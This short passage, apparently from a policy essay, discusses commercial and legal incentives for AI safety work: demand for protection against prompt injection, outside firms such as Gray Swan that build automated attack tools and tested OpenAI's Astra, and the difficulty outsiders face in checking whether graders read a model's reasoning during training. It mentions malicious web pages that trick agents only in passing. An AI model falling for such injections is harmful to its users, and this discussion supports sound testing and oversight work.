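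Customers and governments can change that calculation. Companies already have a reason to pay for protection against prompt injection. Outside firms can also specialise in testing. Gray Swan, for example, develops automated tools for attacking AI systems, and OpenAI worked with it to test Astra. New laws can create demand too, though OpenAI's governance framework suggests they will create more demand for tests and documents than for changes to training.

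Demand will probably be weakest for methods whose use outsiders can't check. A customer can test whether a malicious web page tricks an agent, but she can't find out whether a grader read the model's reasoning during training unless the developer tells her or a regulator inspects.
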